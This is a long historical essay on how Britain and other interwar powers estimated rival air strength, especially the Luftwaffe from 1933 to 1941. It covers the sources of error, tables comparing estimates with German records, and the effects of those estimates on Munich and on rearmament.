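# Interwar intelligence estimates of rival military capabilities and their errors

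## How governments estimated a rival's forces between the wars

Between the end of the First World War in 1918 and the campaigns of 1939–1942, governments estimated the strength of their rivals' armed forces to decide how many aircraft, ships and divisions to fund, and whether they could risk a war. Several estimates were badly wrong. Britain thought the German air force, the Luftwaffe, had more aircraft than it did, while American and British officers underrated Japanese aircraft, torpedoes and pilots. Germany misjudged the forces the Soviet Union could field in 1941.

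All of these were mistakes about capability. A capability estimate is a judgement of what a rival's forces could do, not of what its leaders intend to do with them. An American military dictionary quoted in the CIA's *Notes in National Intelligence* defined enemy capabilities as the courses of action "of which the enemy is physically capable".

A government can misjudge a rival's intentions without misjudging its forces, or the reverse. The air historian Sebastian Cox, in *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, quotes a minute of 2 May 1940 in which a British air intelligence officer correctly expected Germany to invade Holland. The officer thought Germany wanted air bases for an attack on Britain, but the German army was in fact heading round the Maginot line, the French border fortifications, and into France. This error about intention did not depend on how many aircraft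 the Luftwaffe had. In practice, though, estimates of a rival's forces tend to influence judgments about its motives. Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American estimators in the early Cold War wrote separate papers on Soviet intentions and Soviet capabilities. Yet when Soviet strategic forces grew in the late 1970s, estimators again tended to infer aggressive intentions from the numbers.

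### From sightings to a total

Interwar staff officers estimated the size of a foreign air force from several factors, some observed and some assumed, because they could not count it directly.

Governments began with the order of battle, the list of a force's units with their size, equipment and location. Some of the best evidence on the Luftwaffe came from radio traffic. Before the war, German bombers and transports used their unit markings as call signs, so operators at the RAF's listening station at Cheadle, who had followed this traffic since 1935, could work out which units existed. Call signs alone did not show how many aircraft a unit held, so the British assumed 12 for each Staffel, the basic German air unit, roughly a squadron. Multiplying the number of units by their assumed size gave first-line strength, the number of aircraft in combat units, excluding reserves and training aircraft.

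That product can easily exceed the number of aircraft a rival can send up on a given morning. A unit may have fewer aircraft than its establishment, the number it should have on paper. In December 1935 Sir Philip Sassoon, the under-secretary for air, put the RAF's first-line establishment at about 1,180 aircraft and added that some units were still forming and not yet up to strength, according to Hansard (1935), the official record of Parliament. Some of a unit's aircraft will also be under repair. Serviceability, the share fit to fly on a given day, varied a good deal by type. The HyperWar Foundation's *Strength and Serviceability of Luftwaffe Units*, a table transcribed from an official history, gives figures for the two air fleets that made up the bulk of the German force facing Britain on 10 August 1940. In those fleets, 875 of 1,232 long-range bombers were serviceable (71 per cent),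 compared with 702 of 813 single-engined fighters (86 per cent).

Estimators then added factory output and the reserve aircraft kept ready to replace first-line losses. Output figures misled anyone who assumed that every new aircraft was a bomber or a fighter. Germany built 5,112 aircraft in 1936, but only 2,530 were combat types, according to figures from the United States Bombing Survey, an American study of the air war, in another table from the HyperWar Foundation.

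Suppose officers in country A correctly identify 60 squadrons in country B. They assume that each squadron has ten aircraft, that 70 per cent of aircraft are serviceable, and that reserves equal half the first line. If each squadron actually has eight aircraft and the other assumptions are right, their estimates of first-line, serviceable and reserve aircraft will all be 25 per cent too high.

| | A's estimate | B's real force |
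|---|---|---|
| Squadrons | 60 | 60 |
| Aircraft per squadron | 10 | 8 |
| First-line strength | 600 | 480 |
| Serviceable (70 per cent) | 420 | 336 |
| Reserves (half the first line) | 300 | 240 |
| First line plus reserves | 900 | 720 |

One wrong factor has raised every later line by 25 per cent. A second error multiplies with the first. If A's officers had also assumed 80 per cent serviceability where the truth was 60, they would expect 480 aircraft in the air when B could manage 288, an excess of two-thirds. Errors can also cancel. Had B possessed 75 squadrons of eight aircraft, and had A's officers found only 60 squadrons but credited each with ten, their first-line total of 600 would have been right, and comparing totals would not have revealed that both factors were wrong. Officers add production month by month instead of multiplying it, so an error of 20 aircraft a month increases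 the total error by 20 each month until someone corrects it.

The later steps of a real estimate could rest on very little evidence. In June 1940 British air intelligence estimated that Germany could drop 4,800 tons of bombs in a day. When a sceptic questioned the figure, the head of the German section explained that it assumed 80 per cent of the bombers would fly with full loads, some of them twice. It also applied only to the first day, after a period of rest and with reserve crews standing by. Cox notes that the committee paper giving the figure mentioned none of these conditions. Five weeks later, when most German units had rested and re-equipped, 71 per cent of the main bomber force was serviceable, as the August table shows.

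Multiplication gives only an estimate of quantity. Capability also includes how fast a fighter flies, how far a torpedo runs and how well a pilot shoots, and estimating these requires other evidence. In *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a study of American intelligence on Japan, Pyke (2016) warns that an aircraft's top speed can vary greatly with altitude, so two speed figures are hard to compare without their altitudes.

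### Sources and staffs

Most of the evidence came from what diplomats could see or ask for. An attaché was an officer at an embassy who openly gathered information on the host country's forces. The US Army's attachés in Rome, Berlin and Tokyo "were not spies", in the words of the CIA's *Role of US Army*. They collected weapons specifications, doctrine and orders of battle, and sent thousands of reports to Washington, where most were neglected.

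Asking a rival government about its forces could work remarkably well. In the 1920s the Japanese Navy Ministry answered the American naval attaché's letters about its air units, aircraft numbers and planned air stations. In 1925 it wrote that its reserve of airmen was difficult to express in figures. When the attaché requested a meeting, a Japanese officer explained that there were no reserves. American visitors also toured Japanese aircraft factories at leisure and talked with designers and workmen. But the host country could cut off this information, and Japan largely did so after 1937.

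Where governments were secretive, the press published its own estimates, which were often wrong. *The German Air Force* (1939), a trade-journal article, complained that no subject attracted wilder misstatements, because Germany treated the export of information about its air force as a form of high treason. In July 1940 a newspaper report, *Air Strength*, gave an expert's estimate that Germany had 18,000 first-line aircraft, about four times the highest figure that German records support. Newspapers could also underrate their own country's forces. In *Sir Philip Sassoon's Statement* (Hansard, March 1935), Sassoon objected to public statements that the RAF was no stronger than Romania's air force, when the RAF's first line was four times as large. He also read the House of Commons an American commission's finding that the American press thought the country's military aircraft hopelessly inferior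 to Europe's, while British newspapers were praising American aircraft at the expense of British ones.

Agents and friendly foreign services supplied part of the rest, and intercepted radio supplied another part. British stations could pick up the long-range sets of German bombers and transports, but the fighters' short-range voice radio did not carry to Britain until German units moved to the Channel coast in 1940. Aerial photography became one of the two best sources of the war but was hardly used in peacetime. The British Army interpreted all air photographs under an old agreement, and the RAF put its first officer on the work in March 1938. A few covert flights over Germany followed shortly before the war.

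The staffs that interpreted this information were tiny. British air intelligence shrank between the wars to just under 40 officers in some 25 sub-units, and between a third and a half of the officers were retired men whom the Air Ministry had re-employed, according to Cox in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997). By 1945 it had more than 700 officers. Before the war it divided its work by country, so one small section covered the Luftwaffe's order of battle, the German aircraft industry and the choice of targets in Germany.

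Intelligence was weakest on technical questions. Early in 1939, the scientists who advised the British government on air defence asked whether Germany was developing radar, and the intelligence services could not tell them. The physicist R. V. Jones began work to fill this gap on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. In February 1940 his backers tried to get him one assistant, but the Admiralty blocked the appointment, saying there was not enough work for two people.

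American arrangements were no stronger. Attachés were the most important source on the Japanese armed forces, yet the US Army never sent an assistant attaché for air to Tokyo, so an infantry or artillery officer watched both of Japan's air services, as Pyke describes. The US Navy eventually sent an air specialist, but its nine interwar naval attachés in Tokyo had no special training in spotting changes in doctrine or technology. At home, army intelligence had so little standing that its officers took on duties such as public relations, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* (2012).

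Germany had many intelligence agencies, but they shared little with each other. The Luftwaffe's intelligence department was subordinate to its operations staff, and its officers also handled troop welfare and censorship. More than a dozen rival agencies outside the armed services kept their findings to themselves. Cox attributes this to the politics of the Nazi state, where information was a source of power.

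### What filled the gaps

Officers had so few facts that they relied on assumptions, and four habits of mind recur in their estimates.

Mirror imaging means assuming that a rival builds, trains and fights as one's own side does. It is most likely when evidence is lacking. An officer who does not know the size of a foreign squadron, for example, may assume it matches his own. American airmen were forced into a version of this. In 1935–36 the War Department forbade the Air Corps Tactical School to collect information on foreign economies, so students learning how to bomb a rival's industry studied factories in the north-eastern United States, as the historian Diane Putney told the Royal Air Force Historical Society.

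Ethnocentrism is judging another people by one's own standards and stereotypes. It need not include a belief in racial inferiority, and it does not always make an estimate inaccurate. Pyke finds ethnocentric language in American reports from the 1920s on Japanese airmen but still rates those reports as accurate.

A worst-case assumption fills a gap in the evidence with the most dangerous plausible value. According to Garthoff, this seemed prudent to American estimators after 1945 because too low a figure might bring defeat, while too high a figure would only lead to stronger defences than necessary. But the errors compound when factors are multiplied, so an officer who raises each of three factors by 20 per cent ends up with an estimate 73 per cent too high.

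Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and explain away evidence that does not. Garthoff gives an example from the "missile gap", the American fear around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet missile tests stopped for a long period in 1958–59. US Air Force intelligence, which already believed in a rapid build-up, concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected unsolved faults. An estimate from December 1957 had allowed for up to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number that year was four.

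### Checking an estimate

Most interwar estimates could not be checked until war broke out, whereas satellites later settled the missile question in peacetime. Wreckage, prisoners, captured equipment and heavy radio traffic then gave staffs evidence they had been unable to get before the war. The campaigns of 1939–1942 are the fairest test of the estimates because the forces that fought in them were still close to the ones officers had been trying to measure. German factories built 8,295 aircraft in 1939 and 39,275 in 1944, so the air battles of 1944 are of little use for judging an estimate made in 1938.

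Combat is only a rough check on an estimate. Surprise and good command can win a battle for the weaker side, and combatants miscount. During the Battle of Britain, the defenders claimed two or three times as many German aircraft as they destroyed. Historians therefore also compare estimates with the rival's own records, but the two figures have to count the same thing.

Governments did not agree on which aircraft to count. Sassoon told the Commons in 1935 that Britain's planned expansion came to about 500 additional first-line aircraft over four years. By the American method, which included replacements, reserves and trainers, Britain would be ordering over 1,000 in 1935 alone. British figures also varied with what they covered. Sassoon put the country's first-line aircraft at about 420 in January 1934, according to Hansard (1934), and at 1,020 in March 1935. The RAF had not grown that much;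 the lower figure covered only aircraft at home and excluded those for the fleet and the second-line machines of the Auxiliary Air Force. In March 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told members that any definition of air parity would be misleading, as Hansard (1938) records.

The size of an estimate's error can depend on which aircraft are counted. In June 1940 British air intelligence credited the Luftwaffe with 5,000 first-line aircraft. Cox gives the actual figure as approximately 2,000, which would make the estimate two and a half times the true number. But the HyperWar Foundation's *First-line Aircraft*, a table that official historians drew from Luftwaffe records, gives 4,549 for 1 August 1940, which would make the estimate only 10 per cent too high, or 20 per cent if the 375 transports in the German total are excluded. Cox must be using a narrower count, because on 10 August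 the bombers, fighters and long-range reconnaissance aircraft facing Britain came to 3,021, of which 2,355 were serviceable. The table's German and British figures are not directly comparable, because the German column gives actual strength while the RAF's 2,913 is establishment.

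## British estimates of the German air force, 1933–1939

The Air Ministry, the department that ran the RAF, began counting German warplanes while the Treaty of Versailles still forbade Germany to have any. At the start of 1933 it thought Germany had at least 127 aircraft powerful enough for military use. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1967) gives the ministry's figure for February 1934 as 338, including 62 under construction. Six weeks later a Foreign Office memorandum put the total at 600. The ministry thought German factories were completing about 60 aircraft a month, so new production could hardly account for the difference. The larger figure probably included either 250 civil aircraft that the ministry believed Germany could convert for war, or 300 Junkers transports it had reportedly ordered.

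Convertible civil aircraft caused some of the widest disagreements. Captain Guest, a Member of Parliament, counted 1,099 of them in March 1934 and 1,800 in July. Lord Rothermere's newspapers gave about 2,400, a third more than the Air Ministry's estimate of Germany's entire licensed civil fleet. Purves attributes the gap to what each side counted. Politicians and journalists added up factories, airliners and sports pilots, which showed what Germany might eventually build. The ministry wanted to know how many squadrons could fight, so it counted an aircraft as first-line only if it belonged to a squadron at an operational airfield and had at least two more aircraft in reserve.

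Estimates of production diverged even more. In early 1934 the ministry thought Germany could raise its monthly output from 60 aircraft to 600 within half a year. French officials and the Rothermere press said that German factories on a war footing could make 2,500 a month, a figure based on Germany's output of much simpler machines in the First World War. Germany actually built an average of 164 a month in 1934 and had only just reached 700 when war broke out in 1939.

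In June 1934 the Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, expected Germany to have 480 first-line aircraft by the autumn of 1935 and 1,440 by 1942. By November they had evidence that Germany planned to expand much faster. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Collier's (1957) official history of Britain's home defence, gives the new forecast as 1,368 aircraft by October 1936, almost the same force more than five years sooner.

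British analysts reached their estimate of 1,368 German first-line aircraft by multiplying 114 squadrons by 12 aircraft each. They later decided that three of the 12 were immediate reserves and should not count as first-line strength. This cut the estimate by a quarter, to 1,026, although the number of squadrons had not changed.

The real squadrons of 1934 were far smaller than either size. At the end of that year Germany had formed 22 squadrons on paper, with 146 aircraft between them, or fewer than seven each. It owned 565 aircraft of types fit for first-line units, but many lacked engines or other essential parts.

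### Baldwin and Churchill, 1934

Winston Churchill, then out of office, was the Air Ministry's best-known critic. In July 1934 he told the House of Commons that Germany's air force was already two-thirds as strong as the RAF's home defence force. In November he said it was approaching equality. He expected it to be at least as strong within a year, nearly 50 per cent stronger by the end of 1936, and almost twice as strong in 1937. Some of his information came from Ralph Wigram, a Foreign Office official who distrusted the ministry's figures.

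Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who would become prime minister the next year, answered for the government on 28 November 1934. He gave the House two estimates of Germany's total number of military aircraft, 600 and 1,000, and said the true number probably lay between them. In *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the RAF, Richards (1953) finds the lower figure "substantially correct", because Germany had no more than 584 operational aircraft that December. Collier defends the whole range, but only by counting trainers and other aircraft unsuitable for the first line.

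Baldwin also said that Germany's real strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe. According to Purves's reconstruction, the ministry started from the higher total of 1,000 aircraft and subtracted reserves on the British scale, which left about 250 for the German first line. Britain had at least 560 aircraft at home, so the German figure was about 45 per cent of the British one. The claim was true by a wide margin, since the German squadrons held only 146 aircraft a month later.

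Baldwin's forecast caused more trouble. He said that in a year Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent in Europe, provided that Germany did not speed up its programme. The forecast assumed that Germany would have about 500 first-line aircraft in November 1935 and ignored the second stage of the German plan. The government's main defence committee received details of that stage two days after the speech, and Baldwin complained in private that he had not had them in time. Collier is unsympathetic, because a document that Baldwin had signed in July already showed the RAF losing its lead during the second stage. Some of Baldwin's listeners also thought he had promised superiority until November 1936, and he did not correct them.

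Churchill was wrong about the German air force of 1934, but his forecast for 1936 was close to the ministry's own later figures. In the autumn of 1936 the Air Staff estimated that Germany had the 114 squadrons they had predicted. At nine aircraft each, this made the German first line 47 per cent larger than the RAF's home force of 696 aircraft. Including the RAF's overseas squadrons would reduce the German lead, but those squadrons could not have defended London at short notice.

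### Hitler's claim of parity, March 1935

In March 1935 the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, and his colleague Anthony Eden visited Berlin, where Hitler told them that the Luftwaffe was already as strong as the RAF. Richards calculates that Germany could not have had more than 1,000 operational aircraft at the time. The RAF had at least 3,000, including reserves.

When the British pressed him, Erhard Milch, the second man in the German Air Ministry, said that Hitler had been thinking of 800 or 850 aircraft and had meant only a rough comparison. Baldwin had publicly given the RAF's first line as 880. Hitler may therefore have compared Germany's total with Britain's first line. Richards considers this more likely than a plain lie but does not rule out a lie. Hitler also said that he wanted only parity with France. Richards notes that Hitler had exaggerated Germany's present strength and understated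 its future strength in the same conversation.

The Air Staff had secret information that contradicted Hitler's claim about German air strength, and continued to hold, correctly, that the RAF was considerably stronger, but the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. Churchill's confident predictions and the confusion after Baldwin's speech had shaken ministers' faith in the Air Staff's sources. Sir Robert Vansittart, the permanent head of the Foreign Office, made Hitler's claim harder to ignore by having it leaked to the newspapers without the government's permission.

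On 22 May 1935 Baldwin told the Commons that he had been "completely wrong" in his forecast of German air strength. The House admired his candour, but Richards thinks the confession was mistaken. The forecast had assumed that Germany would not speed up its programme, and Germany had adopted a faster one in January. Baldwin also admitted that his only new facts came from Hitler, so he was withdrawing a sound British estimate of current strength in favour of a German boast.

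### From too low to too high

In *The Ultimate Enemy*, first published in 1985, Wark (2010) describes how British agencies badly underestimated German rearmament at first and later overestimated it. On the eve of war, they decided, largely on faith, that Britain would win.

The table compares the Air Ministry's main estimates with German figures. Richards knew of no German strength return for any date between December 1934 and August 1938, so the table has no firm German figures to compare with the forecasts for 1936 and 1937.

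| When made | What the ministry estimated | Estimate | German figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1934 | First line in 1942 | 1,440 | 2,999 in September 1938, without transports |
| November 1934 | All military aircraft at the time | 600–1,000 | 565–584 of operational types, December 1934 |
| Autumn 1934 | First line in October 1936 | 1,368, later recounted as 1,026 | None known |
| Mid-1935 | First line in spring 1937 | About 1,500 | None known |
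| Autumn 1936 | First line at an unstated later date | At least 4,000 | 3,579 in September 1939, without transports |
| Spring 1939 | Long-range bombers | 1,650 | 1,180 in September 1939, of which 1,008 serviceable |

The early forecasts clearly support the first half of Wark's account. By 1938 Germany had twice as many aircraft as had been predicted for 1942. The Air Staff made this mistake because they assumed Germany would expand sensibly, supporting its squadrons with reserves, a maintenance organisation and trained men, as they wanted to do themselves. Baldwin told the Commons that a good mechanic needed three years' training and a pilot one year. In 1935 the Air Staff argued that even if Germany had 1,500 first-line aircraft by 1937, it would need two more years to make them ready for war.

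Hermann Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, sent nearly all new aircraft to the first line instead of building up reserves. He also rejected his advisers' recommendation to devote 20 to 30 per cent of production to spare parts. After the Czech crisis of 1938, his chief of supply reported a complete lack of reserves for first-line aircraft. The depots held only 4 or 5 per cent as many engines as were in service.

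This was mirror imaging, although the Air Staff were projecting the RAF they wanted more than the one they had. Britain's expansion programme of July 1934 also put almost everything into the first line, with only £1.2 million for reserves over five years. The Air Staff were right that haste would damage efficiency. On 1 August 1938 only 57 per cent of the Luftwaffe's aircraft, and 49 per cent of its bombers, were serviceable. It had barely two-thirds of its intended crews, and over 40 per cent of those were not fully operational. An estimate that undercounted the Luftwaffe's aircraft was therefore more accurate as a judgement of what it could do.

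Some officials had foreseen that Germany might choose to expand its air force quickly. In 1934 Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the RAF, thought Germany could rapidly build a force of 2,000 aircraft in peacetime and might be able to sustain it in war within five years. His view never reached the Cabinet, because officials thought it "unduly alarming". The Foreign Office also believed the Air Ministry was underestimating Germany's potential. Vansittart had built his own network of informants, including one inside the German Air Ministry who supplied details of budgets and construction.

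In the autumn of 1936 the Air Staff warned that the German first line might grow to at least 4,000 aircraft. They had earlier expected Germany to pause and consolidate. But Germany had more or less openly said that it wanted parity with the Soviet Union, and there were signs that it was speeding up training and production, so the Air Staff now expected it to keep expanding towards that goal.

The totals in the table do not support the claim by one reviewer of Wark's book that British agencies "wildly" overestimated German rearmament in this period. In September 1939 the Luftwaffe was about a tenth smaller than the 4,000 aircraft of the warning, or slightly larger than that figure if transports are included. The estimate of long-range bombers was 40 per cent too high, though part of the excess may be due to classification. Germany also had about 400 dive-bombers and ground-attack aircraft,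 and counting them as long-range bombers would bring the total within 5 per cent of the British figure.

The worst exaggeration was of what these bombers would do to Britain. In the spring of 1939 the Air Staff thought they might drop 700 tons of bombs a day for the first two weeks of a war. Planners could reach such a figure only by assuming that Germany would choose to begin with a knock-out blow from the air, that its bombers would be ready to deliver one, and that the German army would not need them elsewhere. These were worst-case assumptions, and an accurate count of German squadrons would not have corrected them.

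Purves judges the government less harshly than Wark does. He concludes that both ministers and the public were well informed about most aspects of German rearmament, and that official estimates of the Luftwaffe were usually more accurate than those of newspapers and private Members of Parliament. The evidence for 1934 supports him. But the Rothermere press was a low standard of comparison, and Purves was working in 1966, when the published diplomatic documents had a gap from June 1934 to February 1938, whereas Wark could use many unpublished official papers. Their conclusions are also partly compatible, since a ministry can count a rival's present force fairly well and still misjudge how fast it will grow.

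### How many aircraft in September 1939?

Churchill's reputation as a forecaster depends partly on how many aircraft Germany had when war began. His biographer, Martin Gilbert, argued that Churchill's long-term predictions had been right and that Germany had at least 4,300 first-line aircraft. Overy (1984) replied in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939* that the true figure was 2,893 serviceable first-line combat aircraft; Gilbert's figure is 49 per cent higher.

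German records of total strength give figures between the two. The HyperWar Foundation's table lists 4,131 aircraft on 3 September 1939, including 552 transports. Richards gives 3,609 aircraft plus the same 552 transports, a total of 4,161. The two official totals differ by 30, perhaps because a digit was miscopied.

| What the figure covers | Aircraft | Multiple of the RAF's 1,911 |
|---|---|---|
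| Gilbert's minimum for the first line | 4,300 | 2.3 |
| All first-line types with transports (HyperWar Foundation) | 4,131 | 2.2 |
| First line without transports (Richards) | 3,609 | 1.9 |
| First line without transports (HyperWar Foundation) | 3,579 | 1.9 |
| Serviceable combat aircraft (Overy) | 2,893 | 1.5 |

The gap between Gilbert's figure and Overy's comes mostly from transports and aircraft under repair. Overy's figure is about 80 per cent of the German first line excluding transports, a plausible serviceability rate for an air force that had prepared for war. It is the best guide to how many aircraft Germany could send into action that week. Gilbert was wrong to present 4,300 as a minimum for the first line.

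Overy's number is still a poor match for the British total, because the RAF's 1,911 was an establishment figure, with no deduction for aircraft under repair. The fairest available comparison uses the German first line without transports, which gives Germany a lead of nearly two to one over the whole RAF and about 2.4 to one over the 1,476 RAF aircraft at home. Churchill had predicted a lead of almost two to one for 1937, but in September 1938 the German lead over the whole RAF was still only about 1.5 to one. He was right about the direction of change, but by this measure he expected the Luftwaffe to grow faster than it did.

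Press estimates of German air strength also varied with the method used. The Spectator's *Germany's Air Strength* (1939) reported one calculation that Germany could have mobilised 5,500 to 6,000 first-line aircraft at the end of 1938, while methods it described as more usual gave between 3,200 and 4,209.

### What Germany chose to show

Germany could influence most of the diplomatic sources that British air intelligence relied on. German officials began by testing how much they could reveal. In June 1933 an official of the German Air Ministry told the British air attaché that trying to keep German air rearmament secret was useless. He withdrew the remark when Britain protested. The attaché believed that Germany had staged the interview to find out how Britain would react to open rearmament.

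Once the Luftwaffe was public, its leaders had reason to exaggerate its size. Göring wanted high numbers to impress Hitler and to help Hitler impress the world. In May 1935 Göring said he hoped to have 2,000 aircraft, perhaps by the end of the year. The British Air Staff interpreted this statement well, accepting that Germany might have 2,000 military aircraft of all kinds by then, but not 2,000 first-line aircraft by the British definition. German disclosures could also be accurate. In the autumn of 1936 the German government told Britain in confidence that the second stage of its expansion was nearly complete, which agreed with what the Air Staff already believed.

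Factory tours and flying displays impressed visitors to Germany. Charles Lindbergh, the American who had made the first solo flight across the Atlantic, toured German air bases and factories several times from 1936. In September 1938 he told the American ambassador in London that Germany had more air strength than all other European countries combined. Figures published a few months later do not support him. *Air Strengths*, a newspaper report of January 1939, cited a Sunday Times estimate that Germany had 3,200 aircraft at the time of the Munich crisis, while Britain, France and Czechoslovakia together had 3,950, not counting Soviet aircraft. The estimate for Germany was close to the 3,307 in the Luftwaffe's own records.

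General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, toured Germany in August 1938. His hosts showed him the He 100, a very fast prototype fighter, in flight and implied that it would soon be in mass production, though the Luftwaffe never adopted it. Vuillemin then told his government that the French air force would last barely two weeks against the Luftwaffe. He had good reason to worry, because French squadrons had many obsolete aircraft, but the display did not show him that German squadrons were missing crews and had grounded bombers.

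German authorities also told an American aviation editor that their factories were making 800 aircraft a month, enough to replace the whole first line in four months. Those figures implied a first line of 3,200 aircraft, which was nearly right, but actual production in 1938 averaged about 436 a month. Anyone who believed the production claim would have badly overestimated how quickly Germany could replace its losses.

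German deception seems to have worked better on ministers and visitors than on the officers who made Britain's estimates. The Air Staff rejected Hitler's claim of parity and Göring's claim of 2,000 aircraft. Its own large errors came mostly from its assumptions about German planning rather than from deception.

### Munich

In March 1938 Britain's Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services, told ministers that Germany would dominate the air in a war over Czechoslovakia. They warned that the whole Luftwaffe might concentrate on Britain, as Germany's most promising way to win. In September, after meeting Hitler at Godesberg, Neville Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had flown home up the Thames and imagined German bombers following the same course. Later that month Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take Czechoslovakia's border regions.

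The Luftwaffe had made almost no preparations for an air attack on Britain. Its plan for Czechoslovakia was to destroy the Czech air force, hinder the movement of Czech reserves and support the advancing German army. In the west, its main tasks were to attack the French air force and help stop an Allied advance. In August a staff officer said that Germany could manage only pinpricks against Britain. In late September the general whose air fleet was responsible for operations against Britain told his superiors that he did not have the means for a war of destruction against it. By cutting back flying and training, the Luftwaffe had made a respectable share of its aircraft serviceable by the end of September, but it could not produce trained crews or spare engines in a few weeks.

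In 1938 the British misjudged the readiness and likely use of German aircraft more than their number. The way Britain organised its intelligence made this error harder to notice. Wark (1984), in *British Military and Economic Intelligence*, found that for most of the decade the Chiefs of Staff collected details from the three service departments and an economic intelligence centre without trying to synthesise them. If officers had combined the army's and the air force's evidence, they might have asked how Germany could use the same aircraft to invade Czechoslovakia, guard its border with France and bomb London.

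Accounts differ on how much the estimates influenced Britain's decision at Munich. According to *The German Air Force*, an article of the time, claims of German air superiority helped form opinion about Munich. The publisher's account of *The Ultimate Enemy* calls faulty intelligence crucial to the policy of appeasement, but there is good evidence against this stronger claim. By September 1938 many leading appeasers thought that Britain and France could defeat Germany in a war, and the British military had come to expect the same final outcome. They were deterred by the harm a war would do. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told the Cabinet that he could not justify an action that would cause such untold suffering.

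Fear of bombing increased the suffering that ministers expected from a war, so the estimates did matter. But memories of the First World War would have weighed on ministers even if they had known exactly how many Luftwaffe aircraft were serviceable. According to a review of Wark's book, Chamberlain used intelligence to support what he already thought and discarded whatever was inconvenient. If so, a more accurate estimate would have given his opponents a better argument but might not have changed his mind. Such estimates probably had a greater effect in France, because Vuillemin headed the air force and was warning a government that had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia.

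### Rearmament

British air rearmament at first followed the estimates closely. In July 1934 the government responded to what it knew of the German plan with a programme for 960 first-line aircraft at home by about the start of 1939. In May 1935 ministers raised the target to 1,512 aircraft by March 1937, because they expected Germany to have about 1,500 by that spring.

The Air Staff, who correctly believed that the RAF was still ahead, had proposed to complete the expansion by March 1939. They feared that very rapid growth would fill the RAF with novices and outdated machines. The Cabinet, which had wrongly believed Hitler, insisted on the earlier date. A false report of German strength thus led Britain to expand faster than an accurate one would have. But the resulting programme was weak, because it provided few reserves and three-sevenths of the planned bombers could not reach worthwhile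 targets in Germany from British airfields. Collier cites evidence that the Germans saw it partly as bluff.

A better programme followed in February 1936. It raised first-line strength at home to only 1,736 aircraft, but it replaced light bombers with medium ones and provided £50 million for reserves. That autumn the Air Staff warned of at least 4,000 German aircraft, but this time the government did not respond in proportion. In February 1937 the Cabinet rejected a new expansion plan, though it agreed to more airfields and recruits, and later that year it rejected another plan because of the expense.

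For more than a year, the government's worries about money had outweighed a high estimate of German air strength. The German occupation of Austria in March 1938 overcame those worries, and ministers approved that second plan within days. They also dropped the rule that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. Monthly aircraft production rose from 158 in April 1938 to nearly 800 by the outbreak of war, when it equalled Germany's.

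The same fear of bombing led Britain to improve its defences. Early in 1935, while politicians were arguing over Baldwin's figures, a scientific committee at the Air Ministry took up a proposal to detect aircraft by radio echoes. On 26 February a test using a beam from the Daventry radio station detected a bomber up to eight miles away. By the end of the year the government had approved the first five stations of a coastal radar chain. Unlike the race for parity, radar did not require Britain to know whether Germany had 1,000 bombers or 1,600. In Collier's view, the otherwise ill-fated expansion programmes of 1934 and 1935 had the redeeming effect of drawing Britain's attention to air defence.

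## How the British count of German aircraft was corrected, 1940–1941

In June 1940, as France collapsed, British air intelligence estimated that Germany had 5,000 first-line aircraft and another 7,000 in reserve. It thought 2,500 of the first-line aircraft were bombers, able to drop 4,800 tons of bombs on Britain in a day, almost seven times what the Air Staff had feared in the spring of 1939. Cox puts the true first line at about 2,000 aircraft and the reserve at 1,000.

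On 20 June, the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, which pooled the work of the three services, gave the Chiefs of Staff a more detailed estimate in *The Present Situation in Germany* (1940). The paper listed 5,350 operational aircraft, excluding 500 transports. These included 2,600 long-range bombers and bomber-reconnaissance aircraft, 500 dive-bombers and 1,500 fighters. The committee also concluded that Germany's losses in France had not harmed its ability to fight on until at least early autumn.

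The reserves were the weakest part of the estimate. The committee listed 6,296 reserve aircraft, more than one for every first-line aircraft. The RAF would have wanted reserves on that scale, but Göring had not built them. The committee also thought German factories were building about 1,250 aircraft a month. The average for 1940 was 902, according to the HyperWar Foundation's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, a table drawn from official records. Using the higher rate for six months would have added about 2,000 nonexistent aircraft to the count.

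### Lindemann and the 4,800 tons

Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's personal scientific adviser, questioned the tonnage. On 5 July he met Group Captain Elmhirst, the head of air intelligence's German section, who explained the assumptions behind it, chiefly that 80 per cent of the bombers would fly and some would fly twice. Elmhirst thought the Germans might keep up one or more sorties a day for the first week, but with fewer and fewer aircraft.

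The committee paper had given the figure without these conditions, so its readers could easily mistake the most Germany might do on one day for what it could do every day. By contrast, the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Seaborne and Airborne Attack on the United Kingdom and Ireland* (1940), a draft of 22 June from the same weeks, estimated that Germany could keep up attacks by 400 to 500 bombers a night under average conditions.

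Elmhirst then used decrypted German messages to revise his estimate. He now assumed that 50 per cent of the bombers would be available and would average one sortie a day, delivering 1,800 tons of bombs daily. If the total was still 2,500 bombers, that meant 1,250 sorties a day with an average load of 1.44 tons.

The same load of 1.44 tons per sortie also accounts for the original figure of 4,800 tons. Eighty per cent of 2,500 bombers is 2,000, and they would have had to fly 3,333 sorties to drop that much, so two-thirds of them would have flown twice. Lowering the share of bombers available cut the estimate by 1,800 tons, and removing the second sorties cut it by another 1,200.

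| | Bombers | Share flying | Sorties by each | Total sorties | Tons, at 1.44 a sortie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June estimate | 2,500 | 80% | 1.67 | 3,333 | 4,800 |
| July revision | 2,500 | 50% | 1 | 1,250 | 1,800 |
| German strength, 10 August | 1,232 | 71% | 1 (assumed) | 875 | 1,260 |

The bottom row applies the British load to the two air fleets that made up most of the force facing Britain. By that measure the revised estimate was still 43 per cent too high. Its two errors partly cancelled, since it doubled the number of bombers but understated the share that could fly. The assumed share of 50 per cent may have been about right in early July, when many units were still refitting after the French campaign.

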